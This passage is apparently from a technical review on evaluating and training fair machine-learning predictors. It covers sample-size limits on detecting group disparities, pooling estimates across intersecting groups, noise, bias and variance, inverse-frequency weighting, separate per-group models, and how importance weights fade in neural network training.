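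*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measures how often such a test misses a real disparity. Its simulation set the predictor to correctly identify 85% of positive cases in a large reference group and 70% in several small groups, a gap of 15 percentage points. The table shows how often the gap was statistically significant, using standard errors from the formula above.

| Positive cases in the small group | Standard error (points) | Gap detected |
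|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.5 | 9% |
| 30 | 8.4 | 52% |
| 120 | 4.2 | 95% |

These are numbers of positive cases, not members, so a group with a base rate of 10% would need about 1,200 members to reach the last row. The 9% in the first row is little better than the test's false alarm rate, which was 7% in the same kind of simulation for groups that had no gap.

Small samples can distort training as well as evaluation. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* compares two penalties that discourage gaps between groups during training. One penalises every gap, and the other mainly penalises the part of a gap that exceeds what chance could explain. In groups with about six positive cases in the training data, the first penalty reduced the gap by 9.0 points in the training data but by only 3.7 points in new data, because it had partly corrected for chance differences in the training sample. The second reduced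 the gap by 9.8 points in the training data and 7.1 points in new data, and the overall accuracy of the predicted risks was similar. However, the second penalty does little about a real gap that is too uncertain to be statistically significant.

When a small group shows no significant disparity, it is best to treat the question of whether one exists as unresolved, as *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends. An evaluator can report the raw disparity with its interval and the number of cases, and look for other evidence, such as which inputs the predictor uses and how people apply its predictions.

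Pass-or-fail verdicts are especially likely to change when the measured result is close to the limit. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, kept models, records and thresholds fixed and changed only the numerical precision of the calculations or the software that ran them. One language model failed an audit by sex at full precision, with a gap in positive predictions of 5.7 points against a limit of 5, but its 8-bit version passed with a gap of 4.2. For every verdict that changed in their main comparisons, the sampling interval around the measured result included the limit, so the data did not clearly support either verdict.

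### Pooling related groups

Evaluators often merge small groups into an "other" category. This gives a larger sample, but the average error may describe none of the merged groups. Herlihy and colleagues instead estimate every group's error with one regression that has terms for each attribute, such as being female or over 80, and for combinations of attributes. A penalty shrinks terms that the data support only weakly. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 therefore draws on data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other patients over 80, and it relies more on the group's own data as the group grows.

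Pooling reduces random error but adds some systematic error. For example, a pooled estimate for a group of six patients might give a weight of one quarter to the group's own data and the rest to data from related groups, whose error is 10%.

| Group's true error | Typical error of its own estimate | Average pooled estimate | Typical error of the pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14.6 points | 11.25% | 5.2 points |
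| 40% | 20 points | 17.5% | 23 points |

Here the typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, and the related groups' error is assumed to be known exactly. Pooling works well for a group that resembles the related groups, but it gives a misleading estimate when the predictor fails on one particular combination of attributes. Such failures are a main reason to examine intersecting groups.

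The *Gender Shades* audit found a failure of this kind. Microsoft's software made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Adding the separate effects of sex (1.7 points) and skin type (6.0 points) would predict an error of 7.7% for darker-skinned women, but the measured error was 20.8%. Herlihy and colleagues' regression can represent such an interaction, and they suggest testing whether the simpler version fits. With six patients, however, that test would have little chance of detecting an interaction.

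The method was considerably more accurate than separate estimates on two public datasets and several partly simulated ones, especially for small groups. This is an average result, so it doesn't rule out large errors for an unusual group.

### Why the best possible predictor has unequal errors

More data would make the estimate of each group's error more precise, but the groups' errors might still differ. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) ask what differences to expect from the best possible predictor, which gives each person their true risk given the available inputs. If false positives and false negatives count equally, the predictor's threshold is 50%, and it is wrong about a person with risk r with probability min(r, 1 − r). A group's error is therefore higher when a larger share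 of its members have risks near 50%.

One cause is covariate shift, where the groups have different distributions of inputs but people with the same inputs have the same risk. Suppose patients with a low blood test result have a 10% risk of disease and those with a high result have a 60% risk, whichever group they belong to. The best predictor outputs "no disease" for a low result and "disease" for a high one. It is wrong for 10% of patients with low results and 40% of those with high results.

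| | Low result | High result | Group error | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 20% | 16% | 40% | 10% |
| Minority | 30% | 70% | 31% | 7% | 51% |

The minority's error rate is almost twice the majority's, although the predictor treats people with the same results the same way and its risk estimates are calibrated in both groups. The false negative rate, however, is higher for the majority. An evaluator could therefore conclude that the predictor disadvantages either group, depending on which rate they chose.

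Another cause is label shift, where the groups have different base rates but people with the same outcome have the same distribution of inputs. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people in both groups, and that 50% of the majority and 10% of the minority are sick. A predictor that follows the test satisfies equalized odds, with a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 10%. The group errors still differ, at 15% for the majority and 11% for the minority.

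A group-aware predictor can lower the minority group's error from 11% to 10% by predicting that every minority patient is healthy. In this group, 8% of patients are sick with a positive test and 9% are healthy with one, so a patient who tests positive has only a 47% chance of being sick. But predicting that everyone is healthy raises the group's false negative rate from 20% to 100%. Maximizing accuracy within each group therefore causes a large violation of equalized odds. If the loss weighted missed cases slightly more than false alarms, the predictor would again follow the test.

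Pfohl and colleagues also consider groups in which the same inputs imply different risks, or in which the same disease produces different inputs. Even the best possible predictor is not guaranteed to perform equally well across groups in any of their settings. Equal errors can still occur by coincidence, and they can hide a problem if a predictor's avoidable error on one group happens to match the unavoidable error on the other.

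### Comparing groups on equal terms

Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted comparison that controls for a chosen difference between groups. To control for the inputs, they weight each person in the whole population by the probability that someone with the same inputs belongs to the group being evaluated. The weighted population then has the same mix of inputs as the group. The evaluator subtracts the weighted population's error from the group's actual error.

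In the blood test example, suppose the minority is 20% of the population and makes up 8.6% of people with a low result and 46.7% of people with a high one. Weighting each person by the minority's share of their result group gives a population with 30% low and 70% high results, like the minority, and an error of 31%. This equals the minority's error, so the mix of results explains the whole gap. If the minority's error were 36%, 5 points would remain unexplained.

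An evaluator can also control for the outcome or for the predicted risk. Each choice works under particular conditions.

| Control for | Explains the gap when |
|---|---|
| Inputs | There is covariate shift, and the predictor is group-blind or the best possible |
| Outcome | There is label shift and the predictor is group-blind |
| Predicted risk | People with the same predicted risk have the same true risk in every group |

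A predictor can be poor even when differences in inputs explain the whole gap in error between groups. Suppose a group-blind predictor predicts no for everyone in the blood test example. It is wrong about 20% of the majority and 45% of the minority, whereas the best predictor is wrong about 16% and 31%. But the weighted population also has an error of 45%, so the remaining difference is again zero. The comparison therefore can't distinguish unavoidable mistakes from a poor fit that affects everyone with the same inputs. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting the weighted comparison along with the ordinary group errors. Differences in inputs may also result from unequal living conditions or unequal access to care, and matching on them does not make them morally acceptable.

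Pfohl and colleagues checked their analysis in simulations with 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing. In the label shift simulation, half of one group and a tenth of the other had a positive outcome. The single input was normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1 for positives and −1 for negatives. With these settings, the lowest possible errors work out to 15.9% for the first group and 7.0% for the second. The simulated results generally matched the theory. Controlling for inputs removed the differences between groups under covariate shift, or when the groups' inputs hardly overlapped. Controlling for outcomes removed them only for group-blind predictors under label shift.

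They then used Californian census records, where nobody knows the true causes. One task was to predict whether a worker earned more than $50,000. Base rates ranged from 20.0% for Hispanic people to 50.4% for white people, and differences in inputs explained much of the variation in performance between groups. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs improved predictions only slightly. The other task was to predict which people on low incomes had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity improved these predictions for nearly every group, and the other inputs generally did not explain the differences in performance.

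The smallest group in the income task combined Native American, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people and made up less than 1% of the records. The group-blind predictor's predicted risks were miscalibrated for this group. Adding group membership as an input did not correct this, but training a separate predictor for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the predictor trained on all groups together may have fitted this group poorly because the group had so few members.

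### When the data leave people out

The comparisons so far can be uninformative if selection bias makes the data unrepresentative of the people on whom the predictor will be used. One of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations kept 80% of people with negative outcomes in each group, but only 50% of people with positive outcomes in one group and 25% in the other. A hospital's records could have this pattern if many sick people never came in, especially those in one group.

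Among people in the first group with a true risk of 40%, 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% remain in the data as positives and 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% as negatives, so their apparent risk is 20/68, or 29%. For people in the second group with the same true risk, the apparent risk is 10/58, or 17%. A predictor that fits these data perfectly would therefore give very different predictions for two people who have the same true risk but belong to different groups. It would also appear calibrated in both groups, because the test data have the same omissions.

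How much biased sampling harms a predictor depends on what determines who is in the data. If inclusion depends only on inputs or group membership, the best group-aware predictor still gives correct risks, although its measured error can change with the mix of people. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, the predictor's risks are wrong, but people with the same predicted risk still have the same true risk in both groups. If inclusion depends on the outcome together with inputs or group membership, neither property is guaranteed. The evaluator usually can't tell from the data alone which case applies, so they need to know how the data were collected.

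### Noise, bias and variance

If the data are sound, the remaining question is what would reduce a group's error. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into three parts.

- **Noise** is the error of the best possible prediction from the available inputs.
- **Bias** comes from differences between that prediction and the one that most predictors would make if developers trained them on different samples of the same size.
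- **Variance** comes from differences between those trained predictors, and so from the accidents of a particular training sample.

The gap between the 16% and 31% errors in the blood test example is entirely noise. The predictor that always answers "no" adds bias, which raises the errors by 4 and 14 percentage points, respectively.

For yes-or-no predictions, the parts of the error interact, because a predictor that departs from the best answer is sometimes right by luck. Suppose a patient's risk is 30%, so the best answer is no, and a fifth of trained predictors answer yes. The average error is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%, only 8 points above the minimum of 30%. Chen and colleagues' formula accounts for this by multiplying the noise by a factor that depends on how often the trained predictors give the best answer. The noise terms therefore do not cancel exactly when one compares two predictors'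 yes-or-no errors, although Chen and colleagues say they do. The terms do cancel for squared errors.

The split indicates which remedies can work.

| Remedy | Noise | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people from the same source | No effect | Little effect for a fixed type of model | Reduces it |
| More informative inputs | Reduces it | Can change it either way | Can increase it |
| A more flexible model | No effect | Reduces it | Often increases it |
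| Greater weight on the minority | No effect | Can move it from the minority to the majority | Often increases it |

Weighting can help when a model is too simple to fit both groups well, but it adds no information. It often increases variance because the fit depends more heavily on a few people, which reduces the effective sample size. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, making their errors equal, on average over training samples, requires adding bias or variance or using new information.

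*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026), which describes a method for finding subgroups with poor predictions, uses "bias" and "variance" differently. It defines bias as a difference between groups in the average of prediction minus outcome, and variance as a difference in the spread. An essay-scoring system that consistently marks down non-native speakers has bias, and one that scores some of them accurately and others arbitrarily has variance. This kind of variance includes variation in outcomes that nobody could predict, so a high value doesn't imply that more training data would help.

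### Collecting more data

Chen and colleagues estimate the value of more data from a learning curve. They train on samples of increasing size n, measure each group's error, and fit

error = a × n^(−k) + d.

More data reduces the first term. The error that remains with unlimited data is d, which consists of noise and any lasting bias. If k = ½, for example, quadrupling the data halves the first term. The estimate of d can be inaccurate because it is extrapolated from practical sample sizes, where the first term dominates.

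In the Adult census data, Chen and colleagues' predictor had a false negative rate of 38.8% for men and 44.8% for women, and a false positive rate of 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women. Increasing the training sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%. They estimate that with unlimited data, gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain, so more data of the same kind would barely reduce the existing false positive gap of 7.8 points. One estimate of the lowest achievable error was 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, which suggests that noise explains much of the difference in overall accuracy.

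When noise is the problem, the next step is to find out which inputs are missing. Chen and colleagues looked for parts of the population with unusually large gaps in error rates. Among people in executive or managerial jobs, the false negative rate was 41.2% for women and 15.7% for men, compared with 54.3% and 46.1% in other jobs. They suggest that a finer classification of managerial jobs might help, though they did not test this.

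They also predicted deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. White patients were 70.8% of the data, but Hispanic patients, at 3.4%, had the lowest error, so group size was a poor guide to which groups had high error. Error fell in every ethnic group as the training sample grew, and some of the gaps narrowed. Among cancer patients, the error still ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so they are a natural group to seek better inputs or more cases for.

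A third study, of book review ratings, found a mean squared error of 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. The learning curves suggested that collecting more reviews for the less represented gender could eliminate the gap. Chen and colleagues conclude that more data are often enough to improve fairness. That is reasonable if "improve" means narrowing a gap, but only the book review study suggested that more data of the same kind could close one completely.

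The amount of data also affects whether groups should have separate predictors. In Chen and colleagues' preliminary tests, separate predictors increased the error in both groups because each predictor was trained on fewer people. Pfohl and colleagues had about 950,000 records for their income task, and separate predictors improved calibration even for the smallest group. But adding records doesn't correct selection bias if they come from the same source. In the example with a true risk of 40%, a larger sample would only make the incorrect estimates of 29% and 17% more precise.

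## When inverse-frequency weights change the trained predictor

Giving minority members more weight in training can leave the trained predictor unchanged, or it can lower the minority's error while raising the majority's error by a larger amount. The result depends on which inputs the predictor takes, how flexible the model is and how much data the developer has.

### The best predictor under group weights

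Training searches the predictors that a model can represent for the one with the lowest average loss on the training data. With weights, it minimises

(1/n) × the sum over all n people of (weight × loss).

With the inverse-frequency weights that Zhao uses, 1/(1 − α) and 1/α, this equals the sum of the two groups' average losses.

To find the best predictor, consider everyone who has the same inputs, or "feature value". The predictor must give all of them the same answer. Suppose they include n0 majority members, of whom a share r0 are positive, and n1 minority members, of whom a share r1 are positive, with weights w0 and w1. Answering no costs w0n0r0 + w1n1r1, the weight of the missed positives. Answering yes costs w0n0(1 − r0) + w1n1(1 − r1). Yes is therefore at least as good when

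(w0n0r0 + w1n1r1)/(w0n0 + w1n1) ≥ ½.

The left side is a weighted average of r0 and r1.

If group membership is one of the inputs, majority and minority members never share a feature value. At any feature value, either n0 or n1 is therefore zero, the remaining weight cancels, and the rule is to answer yes when that group's r is at least ½. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022) gives as the standard result that the most accurate group-aware predictor picks the likelier outcome within each group. Its formula does not include group sizes, so group weights cannot change it. The weights also cancel when errors have unequal costs and the threshold is not ½.

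For a group-blind predictor, the weights move the average of r0 and r1 towards one or the other. If r0 and r1 are both above ½, or both below, every weighted average is on the same side, so the prediction stays the same. The weights can change the prediction only at feature values that occur in both groups and for which the groups' most likely outcomes differ.

### One feature value with a conflict

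Suppose 1,000 people share a feature value. Of these, 950 belong to the majority, of whom 30% are positive, and 50 belong to the minority, of whom 80% are positive. The minority's share of the whole population, α, is also 5%.

| Training | Prediction | Majority mistakes | Minority mistakes | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind, no weights | No for everyone | 285 | 40 | 325 |
| Group-blind, inverse-frequency weights | Yes for everyone | 665 | 10 | 675 |
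| Group-aware, with or without weights | No for the majority, yes for the minority | 285 | 10 | 295 |

Without weights, 32.5% of these people are positive, so the best single answer is no. Inverse-frequency weights give each group a total weight of 1,000. The positives then have a weight of 300 + 800 = 1,100 out of 2,000, or 55%, so the best single answer becomes yes.

The weighted predictor makes more than twice as many mistakes as the unweighted one. It makes 380 more majority mistakes and 30 fewer minority mistakes, or about 12.7 extra majority mistakes for each minority mistake avoided. This lowers the group-balanced error, which counts a minority mistake as much as 19 majority mistakes, but someone who thinks a minority mistake should count only ten times as much would consider the weighted predictor worse. The group-aware predictor avoids this trade-off because, in each group, it makes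 only as many mistakes as the better of the other two predictors.

Whether the weights change the prediction also depends on the minority's share of the people with that feature value. With these outcome rates, yes becomes the better answer once the minority has 40% of the total weight at that value. This requires minority members to be 40% of the people there if everyone is weighted equally, but only 3.4% if each minority member has 19 times the weight of a majority member. Inverse-frequency weights therefore change the prediction from no to yes only where the minority's share is between 3.4% and 40%.

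Inverse-frequency weights help little when two groups of similar size need opposite predictions. *Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) gives an example with 604 people in group A and 600 in group B. At each of four feature values, the more likely outcome in A is the less likely one in B. A separate predictor for each group would misclassify 33% of its members. A single predictor trained on everyone makes the best predictions for A, and so misclassifies 67% of B. Inverse-frequency weights barely differ from equal ones, and on these counts the same predictor still has the lowest loss. Requiring equal accuracy would give both groups an error rate of 50%.

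### A model too simple for both groups

Weights can also change the trained predictor when the groups share no feature values, if the model is too simple to predict correctly for both. Suppose sickness depends on a blood marker and the model must use a single cutoff, predicting "sick" on one side and "healthy" on the other.

| Marker value | 1 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 475 majority | 475 majority | 20 minority | 30 minority |
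| Outcome | Healthy | Sick | Sick | Healthy |

The rule "yes above 3" misclassifies only the 30 minority members at 9, while "yes below 7" misclassifies only the 475 majority members at 1. Unweighted training therefore selects "yes above 3". With inverse-frequency weights, the 30 mistakes count as 600 and the 475 count as 500, so training selects "yes below 7". A model with two cutoffs could answer yes only between 3 and 7 and classify everyone correctly, whatever the weights.

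A model is misspecified if no choice of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and outcomes. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied how to weight data when the inputs are distributed differently in the sample and in the population of interest. If the model is misspecified and the sample is large, the best weight for each input is its frequency in that population divided by its frequency in the sample. If the sample is moderate, the best weights lie between these ratios and equal weights. Equal weights are best when the model is correctly specified.

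In the marker example, where the groups share no values, inverse-frequency weights are proportional to Shimodaira's ratio for a population in which the groups are equally large. The weights are justified if the developer cares about that population and the model has to stay simple. Making the model more flexible, when possible, is better because it removes the mistakes instead of moving them to the majority.

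Adding group membership as an input does not make a simple model flexible. In a linear model, it shifts every minority member's score by the same amount, and the other inputs keep the same coefficients for both groups. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example, in which an input above zero means a positive outcome in the majority and a negative one in the minority. The most accurate group-blind linear rule classifies every majority member correctly and every minority member incorrectly. Even with group membership as an input, no linear rule has an accuracy above 50% in both groups.

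Dwork and colleagues define the "cost of coupling" as the largest amount, over all possible populations, by which the loss of the best single model can exceed that of the best set of separate models. They prove that it is at least ¼ for linear regression, linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size. Ustun and colleagues' second example reaches this figure for linear classifiers. It has four blocks of 50 people, with two blocks from each group. The best linear rule that takes group as an input classifies three of the blocks correctly, so its error is 25%, while a separate linear rule for each group makes no mistakes. Trees of unlimited size have no cost of coupling because they can split on group membership first. The cost of coupling describes the worst case, and the difference in loss on a real dataset may be close to zero.

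### Limited data and the variance of weighted training

With limited data, weights can change even a group-aware model that could represent the right answer for everyone. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model simple, and the penalty can pull the minority's predictions towards the majority's. Suppose a model starts from the majority's average outcome and learns a correction c for the minority. If the group averages in the training data differ by d, the minority's weight is w and the penalty has strength λ, training minimises

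αw(c − d)² + λc², which gives c = d × αw/(αw + λ).

With α = 5% and λ = 0.05, unweighted training (w = 1) learns only half of the difference d. Raising the minority's weight to ½/α = 10 increases this to 91%. But d comes from a small sample, so it includes chance variation, and the model learns 91% of that too. Weighting helps here only if enough of the difference is real.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show how weights affect the reliability of training in general. The weighted training loss is correct on average, but it varies more from sample to sample. Suppose a developer chooses among |H| candidate predictors using m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true loss of the chosen predictor exceeds its weighted training loss by no more than

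√(2V(log |H| + log(1/δ))/m) + 2M(log |H| + log(1/δ))/(3m),

where V is the average squared weight and M is the largest weight. For the weights ½/P(group), V = 1/(4α(1 − α)) and M = 1/(2α). The main term therefore depends on m/V, the effective sample size, just as the precision of a measured group-balanced error does.

Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with V, so the extra variation is not just an effect of a loose upper bound. In one of their simulations, weighted training still had an error near 50% with 5,000 examples, because a few extreme points had enormous weights. Inverse-frequency weights for two groups are less extreme, since none exceeds 1/(2α).

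The extra variance means that inverse-frequency weights may not be the best way to achieve even a low group-balanced loss. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, derive the best weights for a group-blind linear regression in which the groups have the same slopes but their average outcomes differ by g. Let p be the minority's share of the total training weight, so p = α means no weighting and p = ½ means full inverse-frequency weighting. If the noise has variance σ² and the model has k coefficients, the expected squared error above the noise is approximately

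½g²(p² + (1 − p)²) + σ²(p²/α + (1 − p)²/(1 − α)) × k/n.

The left-hand term is the bias, which is smallest at p = ½. The right-hand term is the variance, which is smallest at p = α. Minimising the sum gives

p = (½ + ηα)/(1 + η), where η = σ²k/(ng²α(1 − α)).

The table gives the resulting best weight for a minority member relative to a majority member, with α = 5%, 19 coefficients and g measured in standard deviations of the noise. Full inverse-frequency weighting would make this weight 19 in every case.

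| People in the training data | Best relative weight if g = 1 | Best relative weight if g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 17.7 | 7.2 |
| 100,000 | 18.9 | 16.1 |

When the groups differ little, weights close to equal are best unless the sample is very large. A relative weight of 7 can produce a lower group-balanced loss on new people than a relative weight of 19, so a developer who chooses 7 does not necessarily care less about the minority.

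The values of g and σ are unknown for real data, so Holstege and colleagues tune the weights. They set aside part of the training data, train on the rest with some candidate weights, measure the loss on the part set aside, and adjust the weights to reduce it. They tested this on three image and text datasets with five existing weighting methods, retraining only the last layer of a neural network, which amounts to a logistic regression on fixed inputs. Tuning improved the targeted measure in 12 of the 15 combinations of dataset and method, with statistical significance at the 10% level. The improvement exceeded one percentage point in five of them and reached 5.6 points in one. With one method on the CelebA photographs, the gain was largest when they used about 10% of the data. It was smaller at 5%, probably because too few people remained for tuning the weights.

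### Separate models and separate thresholds

In the example with 950 and 50 people, a developer could get the group-aware result by training a separate model for each group, or by keeping one shared score and giving each group its own threshold. Everyone at that feature value has a score of 32.5%, so thresholds of 50% for the majority and 30% for the minority produce the right answers there.

A threshold is a single number, so a developer needs less data to set it than to train a model. But a threshold cannot change the order in which the score ranks a group's members. In Dwork and colleagues' example of an input that has opposite meanings in the two groups, the majority's score ranks minority members in reverse order, and no threshold does better than giving them all the same answer. Solving this problem requires either a separate model or a single model that lets the input's effect differ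 by group.

*To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) defines the "benefit of splitting" as the worst-group loss of the best group-blind predictor minus that of the best separate predictors for each group. At the feature value above, a group-blind predictor that answers yes at random half of the time has a 50% error rate in each group, and no other group-blind rule has a lower worst-group error. Separate predictors have error rates of 30% and 20%, so the benefit is 20 points.

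With unlimited data, the benefit of training separate models for the groups is never negative. Wang and colleagues prove that it is largest when the groups have similar inputs but the same inputs imply different outcomes. It is small when the inputs hardly overlap or imply much the same outcomes. Inverse-frequency weights change a flexible group-blind predictor under the same conditions. So where the weights have the most effect on such a predictor, separate models are likely to be the better choice, if the law permits them and the minority has enough data.

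A model trained only on the smaller group can overfit by learning chance patterns in its small training sample. To address this, Dwork and colleagues train each group's model on everyone, but multiply the weight of people outside the group by a factor θ between 0 and 1. For the minority's model, θ = 1/19 gives the same relative weight as inverse-frequency weighting with α = 5%. The majority's model has its own θ, so improving predictions for the minority need not worsen them for the majority.

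The best θ depends on how similar the groups are. Let Δ be the most by which the difference in error between any two candidate predictors can vary from one group to another. In Dwork and colleagues' analysis, the best choice is to ignore outsiders (θ = 0) once a group has at least

2 log(2|H|/δ)/Δ²

members. With 1,000 candidates, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, that is about 2,100 people. The figure comes from a worst-case bound, and in their experiments they chose θ by testing on held-out data instead.

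The published version, *Decoupled Classifiers for Group-Fair and Efficient Machine Learning* (2018), reports those experiments on 45 public datasets. It compares the group-balanced squared error of linear regressions, using an arbitrary yes-or-no attribute to define two groups of at least 100 people each. Separate models with a tuned θ beat the group-blind model on many datasets and were rarely worse. But separate models trained only on their own group's data did clearly worse on a number of datasets than a single model with group as an input.

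### Checking that separate models harm nobody

Ustun and colleagues propose two conditions for using separate models. Under "rationality", each group's model must be at least as accurate for that group as a pooled model that ignores group membership. Under "envy-freeness", it must also be at least as accurate for the group as any other group's model. Both conditions apply to accuracy on new people, because a model that minimises mistakes on its own group's training data automatically satisfies them on that data.

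The theorem gives a sample size that guarantees both conditions with high probability. With two groups, 1,000 candidate predictors and a 10-point advantage for each group's own model in the training data, the formula gives about 46,000 people per group for 95% confidence. Few minority groups in real datasets are that large. A sample of this size is sufficient but not necessary, and much smaller groups often do well in practice.

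Ustun and colleagues therefore use a procedure that splits the population step by step, for example by sex and then by age, and trains a model for each part. It then tests candidate sets of models on held-out data, discards any that significantly harm a group, and picks the best of the rest. In tests on five datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and two medical ones, the main version of the procedure produced no significant violation of either condition. Training a separate logistic regression for every group produced violations in three of the five datasets.

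This caution can limit gains in accuracy, as it did on the COMPAS rearrest data. Separate logistic regressions for all six groups improved accuracy by up to 11.5 points for one group but violated the conditions three times. The procedure selected two models with no violations, but no group gained more than 2.2 points.

The test for harm compares two models using only the people for whom exactly one of them is right. The separate model is presumed harmless unless the data show otherwise, which is generous when the group is small. Suppose a group has 50 held-out members. The separate model alone is wrong about nine of them, and the pooled model alone is wrong about four. The separate model's error is 10 points higher, but if the two models were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the separate model would occur 13% of the time. Because 13% is above the 10% significance level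 that Ustun and colleagues use, their procedure would keep the separate model. They also mention the reverse test, which uses separate models only when the data show that they help, and this seems the safer default for a group this small.

These methods require a group label for each person. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) aims to avoid harming any group when these labels are unavailable. It jointly learns how to divide people into groups and a model for each group.

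### Telling which case applies

The easiest check is to train the same model with and without weights and count the people whose predictions change. If almost none change, the choice of weights hardly matters. If many do, the developer can count the mistakes added and avoided in each group on held-out data, then look for the cause.

| Change to the training | Result on held-out data | Likely cause of the weights' effect |
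|---|---|---|
| Add group membership to a flexible model | Error falls in one group without rising in the other | The groups share feature values but differ in their likely outcomes |
| Make the group-blind model more flexible | Error falls, and weights have less effect | The model was too simple for both groups |
| Refit the weighted model on resampled data | The minority's predictions change a lot | Too few minority members for such heavy weights |

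The model in the first row must be flexible, or the check can miss a conflict. In Dwork and colleagues' example, giving a linear model group membership improves it little, even though the groups need opposite rules. Training a separate model for each group is a more reliable check if both groups are large enough.

A learning curve helps identify why the weighted and unweighted predictors differ when several causes are present. The developer trains both on increasingly large samples and tracks how often their predictions differ. If the difference shrinks towards zero, limited data probably explains it, and more data from the minority group or lighter weights should help. If it levels off above zero, more data of the same kind will not remove it, and the developer needs a more flexible model, group membership as an input, or an explicit decision about how many majority mistakes to accept for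 each minority mistake avoided.

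## Group weighting in neural networks

Large neural networks can often fit every example in their training data, whatever the group weights. This is because the weights cancel out of the best prediction where only one group has a given feature value, and in a set of photographs or medical scans, almost every example has a feature value of its own. The weights can still change a network's predictions for new people, but how much depends on how long training lasts and on what else restricts the network.

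### How a weight loses its effect

A network for yes-or-no predictions typically computes a score and answers yes if the score is positive. Training lowers a loss that shrinks roughly exponentially as scores move further in the right direction. If a person's score is right by a margin m, the loss is about e^(−m), and a weight w turns it into

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

Multiplying a person's loss by a weight w has the same effect as subtracting log w from that person's margin. For w = 19, that is about 2.9, which is a large change when margins are around 3 but negligible when they are around 100. Margins grow because a network that already classifies everyone correctly can lower the loss further by enlarging all its scores.

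Suppose a model predicts sickness from a blood marker x, with the score ax + b. The patients nearest the cutoff are a healthy majority member at x = 0 and a sick minority member at x = 1, whose weight is w. Other patients have much smaller losses and hardly matter. For a given slope a, the loss e^b + we^(−(a + b)) is lowest when the cutoff is at

x = ½ − (log w)/(2a).

Without weights, the cutoff is at 0.5. With w = 19, it is at 0.21 when the slope is 5, at 0.43 when the slope is 20, and at 0.47 when the slope is 50. As training makes the slope steeper, the weighted cutoff moves back toward 0.5.

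The halfway point is the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples on both sides. Its position depends on where the examples are, not on their weights. Soudry and colleagues had proved that gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, leads a linear model to this boundary when the data are separable, meaning that some linear boundary classifies every example correctly.

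### Experiments and theory

That proof led Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, to test whether the effect of weighting also fades in realistic networks. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each. They tried 17 relative weightings of the two classes, from 256:1 to 1:256, each from nine random starting points. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from unweighted training.

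On average, 82% of the 17 weightings also gave an individual test image the same label, and 78% of the random starts did so when the weighting was the same. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 82% comes from majority votes over the nine starts, which removes some noise. They still suggest that changing the weights mattered little more than changing the starting point.

Separability in this experiment depends on the network and its training sample. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, the network fitted the wrong labels too, and the weights still had little effect. They weighted outcome classes rather than demographic groups, but the argument about shrinking losses is the same for both.

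The effect of the weights can take much longer to fade than ordinary training lasts. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but the predictions under the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. If a developer stops at the usual point, the weights may therefore have a large effect that would almost vanish with more training.

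*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that, for linear models on separable data, weights change how fast training approaches the maximum-margin boundary but not the boundary itself. The paper's bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so halving the distance can require squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. If the data are not separable, the weights have a lasting effect, because the model must make some mistakes and the weights influence which ones.

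### Stopping early or penalising large parameters

The effect fades as scores grow, so a developer can preserve it by preventing that growth. This can be done by stopping training early or by adding an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. In the blood marker example, a penalty that held the slope at 5 would keep the weighted cutoff at 0.21.

Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' effect, but dropout did not. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also discourages overfitting but does not penalise large scores. Byrd and Lipton object that the penalty's strength then determines how much the weights matter, although it has no obvious connection with the error costs the developer had in mind. A weight of 19 no longer means that the trained network makes 19 majority mistakes to avoid one minority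 mistake, so the developer has to measure the trade-off on held-out data.

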